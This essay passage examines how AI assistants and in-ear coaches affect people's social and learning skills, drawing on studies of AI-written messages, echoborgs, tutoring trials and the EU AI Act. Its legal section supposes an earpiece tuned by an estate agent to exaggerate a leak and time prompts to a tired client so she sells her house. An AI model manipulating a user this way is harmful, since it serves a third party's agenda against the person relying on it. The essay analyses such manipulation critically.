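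ChatGPT wrote all the messages, including the unlabelled ones. Readers liked its apology well enough when they had no reason to think a machine was involved.

In daily life, people seldom label messages that AI wrote. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email and asked what they thought of its sender. On a scale where zero was the average, senders scored 0.39 when readers knew the sender had written the email and −0.94 when they knew AI had. Senders scored 0.43 when nobody mentioned AI, so readers seemed to assume that a person had written the message. Yet 46 per cent of these readers had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

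A fourth group learned that AI might have written the email. Their average score of 0.13 implies that they put the chance at about 19 per cent. If people put it at 80 per cent, the score would be about −0.67 by the same arithmetic. People who had written every word themselves would then be judged less favourably because others use AI, and would find it harder to make a sincere apology convincing. For now, anyone who uses AI for a personal message has a strong incentive to hide it.

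In these studies, people only imagined the situations, and they may react less strongly to real ones. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), 1,637 people played games in which one player decided whether to trust another with money. Half could use predictive text to write a message encouraging trust. The predictive text hardly affected how much the other player trusted them, even when that player knew about it. But a stranger in a money game mainly wants to know whether the other person will cooperate, while the sister wants to know whether the woman is sorry.

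Effort doesn't fully explain what people want either. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants thought AI replies showed more effort than human ones but still tended to choose empathy from a human.

### Speaking someone else's words

Would the sister notice the earpiece? Researchers have tested something similar using speech shadowing, in which one person repeats another's words almost immediately. The psychologist Stanley Milgram began using it in the late 1970s to let one person speak through another. He called the combination a cyranoid, after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play helps a handsome but inarticulate man woo the woman they both love.

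Corti's *Developing the cyranoid method* describes two of Milgram's pilot studies. In one, 20 adults talked to people who were repeating Milgram's words, and none of the adults realised it. In the other, panels of teachers interviewed boys of 11 and 12 who were also repeating his words. One teacher noticed an earpiece but took it for a hearing aid. When the adults in the first study learned the truth, some "felt the loss of a person", because the person they had enjoyed meeting did not exist.

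Corti later compared conversations like the adults' with ordinary ones, which Milgram had not done. Forty people each talked for ten minutes with the same man, who for half of them was secretly repeating a woman's words. None of those 20 guessed that he was receiving messages by radio, and 17 thought he was speaking his own thoughts, compared with 19 of the 20 who heard the man's own words.

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg. In one experiment, 41 people thought they were meeting another participant. When the chatbot's replies appeared on a screen, 14 of 21 people said afterwards that they had been talking to a machine. When a woman spoke the replies face to face, only 3 of 20 did.

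Fifteen of the 20 thought the woman was acting or using a script, and some guessed that she was shy or had a disability. The 20 also felt less comfortable than the people who read the replies on a screen. The chatbots of 2015 were clumsy, and their replies took about four to six seconds to arrive. A current model would be much more fluent, so people would probably notice even less.

All these conversations were with strangers and lasted minutes. A sister knows how the woman talks and might well find a sudden, graceful apology suspicious. In *The Body That Speaks*, Gillespie and Corti (2016) asked how long it would take people to notice that a romantic partner was repeating someone else's words, but left the question for later research. They expected that people might soon have routine access to "in-ear cognitive support".

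They also reported that their practised speakers could easily keep going for long periods because they "don't have to think about what to say". Someone who repeats every line from an earpiece might therefore find it restful, and might reconcile with her sister without having thought about her at all.

### Which skills to keep

The arithmetic comparison works for some everyday skills and fails for others.

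| Skill | If the assistant is missing | Judging its advice without the skill | Whether it matters who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | A nuisance | Easy with a rough estimate | No |
| Route-finding | Usually a delay, but dangerous in wild country | Easy on arrival, harder on the way | No |
| Budgeting | Little harm for a week, serious harm over a year | Easy for the sums, hard for the priorities | Only for the priorities |
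| Reading a friend's mood | Trouble at the next conversation | Hard | Often |
| Apologising | Rarely a problem, but sometimes a grave one | Hard | Yes |

Most city drivers can let their route-finding skills fade, but a mountain guide can't. Budgeting involves both kinds of skill. A user loses little by letting an assistant add up her bills and warn her that the money will run out on the 25th. But whether to spend less on holidays or on helping her brother depends on what she values, and if she has stopped thinking about such choices herself, she will find it hard to judge the assistant's answer.

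Apologising also involves some skills that matter more than others. Eloquence matters least, because a clumsy apology can be sincere and may even be more convincing. It is more important to keep the ability to see what one has done and why it hurt. That depends on reading other people's moods, which people need to do many times a day, and they can't easily check their readings against anything else. A friend may also value being noticed as much as anything said afterwards.

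This sorting applies to people who already have the skills. An autistic man who has always found it hard to tell when colleagues are joking has much less to lose from the assistant's prompts, and may gain friendships.

People who use AI for help with relationships don't always come to use it more. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said AI helped them manage their relationships, and these participants tended to use it less over time. One man compared it to a tutor for approaching his girlfriend. Participants like him may have learned what they needed, or their difficulties may have passed.

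## Whether a coach can be built to leave people more capable

A good coach might teach the skills most worth keeping, such as seeing how one has hurt someone. Designers have proposed several ways to build such a coach, but nobody seems to have tested them on one that runs all day. Most of the evidence therefore comes from schools and universities, where researchers can take the assistant away and set an exam.

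### Hints instead of answers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Some had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. Others had a version with safeguards, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of solutions. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

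Students with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Those with the safeguarded version did 127 per cent better during practice. In the exam they scored about the same as the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The safeguards largely prevented the harm, but these students learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

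Newer trials have found better results for AI, even for plain chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without AI straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the second gap could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled fourteen other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

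How students used the chatbot may explain some of the difference from the Turkish result. Most of the undergraduates asked it to explain things, and they were still somewhat ahead a week later. The 9 per cent of users who had it do the work for them handed in much better essays on the day but had lost that advantage a week later. That group is small, so the comparison is weak. The two economists reviewed six experiments that give better evidence, because they randomly steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor. This raised later test scores in four of the six.

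*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and most chose to make students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.59). The trial can't show which designs worked, because most courses combined several. It also shows that it is hard to make a language model withhold answers. One instructor changed the instructions several times, but the model kept answering the discussion questions.

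*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils in which an AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors. But a human tutor checked every message from the AI and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it, which nobody could do for a coach giving advice through an earpiece during a quarrel.

### Help that fades

Scaffolding is structured help that a teacher withdraws as the learner improves. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of how a tutor helped small children build a wooden pyramid.

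An earpiece could use five levels of help. At level 4 it whispers a whole line, at level 3 only a topic ("the roof"), and at level 2 it makes a soft click to signal that something just happened. At level 1 it stays silent and comments afterwards, and at level 0 it does nothing. A simple rule lowers the level by one after a conversation that went well and raises it by one after a conversation that went badly. A woman who starts at level 4 and has four good conversations in a row will have the fifth without help. If the fifth goes badly, she gets comments after the next one. Deciding what counts as going well is the hard part, because a coach that treats calm as success will withdraw its help from someone who has merely learned to give in.

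*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, from INSEAD Knowledge, describes the trial closest to continuous coaching, in which over 200 chess students trained on an AI platform for 12 weeks. All of them got unrequested tips at key moments, and half could also press a button for help whenever they liked. Students with the button improved by 30 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for those without it. They knew they were relying on the button too much, but they went from pressing it about five times a game in the first week to 11 times by the twelfth. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games.

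The students who got only unrequested help learned more than those who could also ask for tips, which complicates the case against proactive assistants. But the platform gave tips sparingly and was meant to make people better at chess. Glessmer (2026), a researcher who published reading notes on the study, adds that both groups improved more than students who had not used the platform, and that 40 per cent of the students who could ask for tips said they would choose "no tips" in future training. People may be willing to limit their own access to help in advance, even if they can't resist asking for it during a game.

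The harm came from asking for help with difficult but manageable problems, while asking about very easy or impossibly hard ones made little difference. If the same is true of conversations, the earpiece should stay silent when the woman could just about cope, and help when her sister starts shouting and she has no idea what to do. Most users would probably prefer the opposite, at least in the moment.

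The right amount of help may also differ between people. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), compulsory AI hints raised weak physics students' results by 0.67 standard deviations, but strong students gained nothing and became worse at managing their own learning. When students could choose whether to use the AI, the strong ones benefited. In the chess trial, by contrast, experts overused the button just as beginners did.

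Simply rationing help seems less promising. Azimi (2026), in *AI literacy over tool design*, randomly assigned 16 master's students to a coach that limited them to 25 hints per session, while 17 others used whatever AI tools they liked. The groups' scores did not differ, though a study this small could easily miss a real effect. Some students used up their hints too early, others hoarded them, and a few looked at classmates' screens. The limits stayed the same throughout, so the study did not test fading. Even at home, some students found themselves asking whether a question was "worth a hint".

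### Boosts in place of nudges

*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) contrasts nudges with boosts, which build people's competence to decide for themselves. For example, a doctor could nudge a patient towards a screening test by booking an appointment that the patient can cancel. A boost would teach the patient to turn percentages into numbers of people, a skill the patient could then use on any test. If 10 in 1,000 people have a disease, and a test flags 9 of them but also flags 89 healthy people, then only 9 of the 98 people with a positive result are ill.

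A boost needs the person's cooperation, because nobody can learn a method without paying attention to it. This makes boosts harder to use secretly. They should also keep working after the intervention ends, whereas people who have only been nudged will tend to go back to what they did before.

Alberts argues in *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies* that most habit apps instead rely on badges, streaks and sometimes guilt, so people who give up the app often give up the habit too. She proposes that apps teach users skills such as monitoring themselves and rearranging their surroundings, and then move to lighter support. On this view, falling use can be a sign of success. Her paper presents no new data, but the pager trial and the AI coaching of empathy, both described earlier, suggest that some gains can last after the help ends.

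Boosts take time, and a person can't learn to do everything. A busy parent may be happy for Muse to write the shopping list for the next twenty years. The same parent might want to learn how to calm a furious teenager, which they have to do themselves.

### Asking for the user's own answer first

An assistant could also wait to give advice until the user has committed to an answer. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that forced people to think before following an AI reduced overreliance, but people liked the most effective designs least.

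Having people start by themselves does not always help them learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text. Some had an AI tutor throughout, and others got it only after reading alone for ten minutes. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, though the researchers had expected the other group to learn more. Chance would produce a gap like this about 7 per cent of the time. The students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared, which may have broken their concentration. However, they had only been asked to read during the wait, not to work out an answer.

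So far, showing people an AI's evidence before its answer, so that they can judge for themselves, has not worked better than showing the answer first. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults practised judging health claims. About eight days later, without AI, those who had seen the evidence first were no better at judging new claims than those who had seen the answer first, and if anything were slightly worse.

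What people do before asking for help may matter more than how the help is presented. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles, some with an AI that revealed part of the solution for a small charge. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often people asked made no clear difference. But keener participants may have both worked alone for longer and learned more.

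The woman with the earpiece can't stop mid-argument to submit her own answer. But on Saturday the coach could ask what she wants to say and what she fears her sister will reply, and on Sunday it could remind her only of her own points. This design fits Clark and Chalmers's condition of past endorsement and leaves the hardest thinking to her.

### Assistants that ask questions

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objected that Giubilini and Savulescu's moral adviser leaves its user too passive because it gives her a verdict. Lara and Deckers's assistant would ask her why she believes something, point out contradictions, supply facts and clarify concepts. It might also warn her that she is tired. The aim is to improve her moral reasoning, so the conversation matters as much as the decision.

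Koralus reaches a similar design through a dilemma. People now face more choices than they can think through, so someone who refuses AI help may become ineffective and lose agency. But someone who lets AI frame her choices may follow priorities that are not hers and so lose autonomy, a danger he calls "autocomplete for life".

He answers that a question can change someone's mind without taking the decision away from them. Suppose a hurried customer usually orders fish and vegetables, and would still choose them after an hour's thought. A banner showing today's most popular dish might make her order something else for fear of missing out, a reason she would reject if she stopped to think. A helpful question moves her towards judgements she would still hold after further questions, without her having to ask them all. Someone who has stocked the fridge with care can eat whatever is in it without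 further thought, and a good assistant would arrange more of life in this way.

Questions can also steer people, as Koralus accepts. The estate agent's earpiece could ask, "Can you really afford to mend that roof?" without mentioning that the sister has offered to pay. Koralus therefore thinks that the assistant must seek the truth. Its user must also own it, be able to keep her thoughts private from companies and governments, and have rival assistants to choose from. None of the big companies' assistants meets all these conditions. He offers no experiments, and the university trial can't isolate the effect of Socratic questioning.

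### Why companies might not build it

Users do not reliably reward a coach that teaches them. In the university trial, exam scores rose but students' ratings of their courses did not. A company that judged its coach by ratings alone would have had no reason to keep those tools. People are also bad at guessing how much they learn. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25 percentage points, but the real gain a week later was about 4. Some students in Azimi's study felt their analytical skills slipping but said the tools were too efficient to give up.

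Companies also have reasons to keep people using a coach. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, point out that nobody designed the calculator to maximise the time people spend on it, while many AI products depend on engagement. They propose that assistants include a plan for returning users to working unaided. A flat subscription slightly weakens a company's incentive to prolong use, because a customer who asks less costs less to serve, but a customer who has learned all she needs may cancel.

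OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules about this. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. A revision in October 2025 added that they should support people's ties with others and not encourage emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers ordinary dependence in more detail. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign.

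The reflection test is a sensible standard, close to Christman's account of autonomy, but it is hard to apply during a conversation. The people who had Claude write their romantic messages kept coming back for more, and only some later said "It wasn't me." A model that sees one request at a time may be unable to tell which of them will regret it.

Rules for a model's replies also leave out much of what makes a coach habit-forming. The company decides how often the assistant prompts the user, whether the prompts become rarer, and how to measure success. A user could receive forty prompts a day that all comply with the Model Spec and still stop thinking about what to have for dinner. Since July 2025, ChatGPT has had a study mode that asks questions and gives hints, but users have to choose it and can switch it off at any time. The launch announcements for Pulse and Muse describe nothing similar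 for everyday life.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Its first ban covers manipulation, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to establish every element of the ban. The table shows how those elements apply to two earpieces, one that the estate agent has tuned to get the house sold and one that serves the woman's own aims but leaves her unable to manage without it.

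| Element of the ban | The agent's earpiece | The loyal earpiece |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, it exaggerates the leak and waits until she is tired | No |
| Its aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Probably | Doubtful |
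| It leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes, if she would have kept the house | Sometimes |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Depends on what she loses | Possibly, over years |

The agent's whispers are not subliminal, because the woman hears them. But under the Act's preamble, a technique can count even if people are aware of it, provided they can't control or resist it. The preamble also doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm. This matters if the software found the late-night tactic by itself, although the agent's lawyers could still argue over the word "purposefully".

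It may be difficult to prove what the woman would otherwise have done. Suppose 30 per cent of families sell when the earpiece uses its late-night prompts and 20 per cent when it doesn't. Then about a third of the families who sold after the prompts would have kept their houses without them, but nobody can say which ones. The Act also mentions groups of people, so evidence about all the agent's clients might be enough.

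The harm must be significant, and it can be physical, psychological or financial. A sale £1,000 below the market price would probably not qualify, but one £60,000 below might. Harm to another person counts, so the regulator could also consider harm to the sister. The preamble includes harms that build up over time, which may help in cases where many small prompts each have little effect.

Article 5's ban on manipulation does not cover honest overhelping. The loyal earpiece is allowed because it uses no forbidden technique, however much skill the woman loses. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It could protect a fifteen-year-old, but it does not list grief. A third bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A European restaurant could not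 use a headset to detect whether staff sound cheerful, but counting how often they say "thank you" is probably not inferring an emotion.

Older consumer law may be easier to use against the agent. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that distort consumers' decisions, even if they don't cause significant harm.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could come closer to regulating everyday coaching, since the European Commission wants it to deal with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. The Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal will have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which usually takes years. Even a strict ban on addictive design might not require an AI coach to teach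 its users anything.

### A withdrawal test

Researchers can measure whether a coach leaves people more capable. Suppose people score 50 out of 100 on difficult conversations before they get a coach and 70 while they use it. The researchers then take the coach away and test them again.

Suppose people score 50 before coaching and 70 with the coach. If they later score 45 without it, that suggests deskilling. A score of 50 suggests that the coach helped while it was on but taught nothing, and a score of 60 means that people kept half of the 20-point gain. The coached score of 70 is a poor guide to which of these will happen. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how well they later did alone.

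Scores can also change for other reasons, so the test needs a randomly chosen control group of similar people who get no coach. The effect of the coach is (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before), where T is the average score of the people with the coach and C is the average score of the control group. If the control group improves from 50 to 55 through ordinary practice, those 5 points are subtracted from the coached group's gain.

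| Unaided score after the coach | Change from 50 | Change in the control group | Effect of the coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −5 | +5 | −10 |
| 50 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| 60 | +10 | +5 | +5 |

The middle row changes most. People using the coach that seemed harmless learned five points less than they would have without it, which is a mild case of never-skilling. Wu and colleagues' results resemble this. People with cheap AI help became faster at the puzzles by 1.32 correct objects a minute, which would look like successful teaching without a comparison group. People without AI improved by 1.95, although the evidence for this gap is weak.

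The groups have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, researchers need about n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people in each group. If d is 0.2, n is 392. With a difference of 0.2, the average person in the worse group does less well than about 58 per cent of the better group. Liu and colleagues found a difference of this size in their second fractions experiment, which had about 300 people per group. Groups of that size give only about a two in three chance of detecting such a difference.

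People also drop out. The health-claims study lost 14 per cent of its participants in about a week, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit about 460 people per group for 392 to finish. Adjusting for participants' first scores would cut the number who must finish by about half, to around 200 per group, if first and final scores have a correlation of 0.7.

For the earpiece, actors could play a difficult relative, and raters who don't know who used a coach could score the conversations. The researchers should test people within a few days and again after three months, because a lost skill may come back with practice. They should also ask everyone what they want from their families at the start and again at the end, because the agent's earpiece might get its users to 60 while leading them to care mainly about the price of the house.
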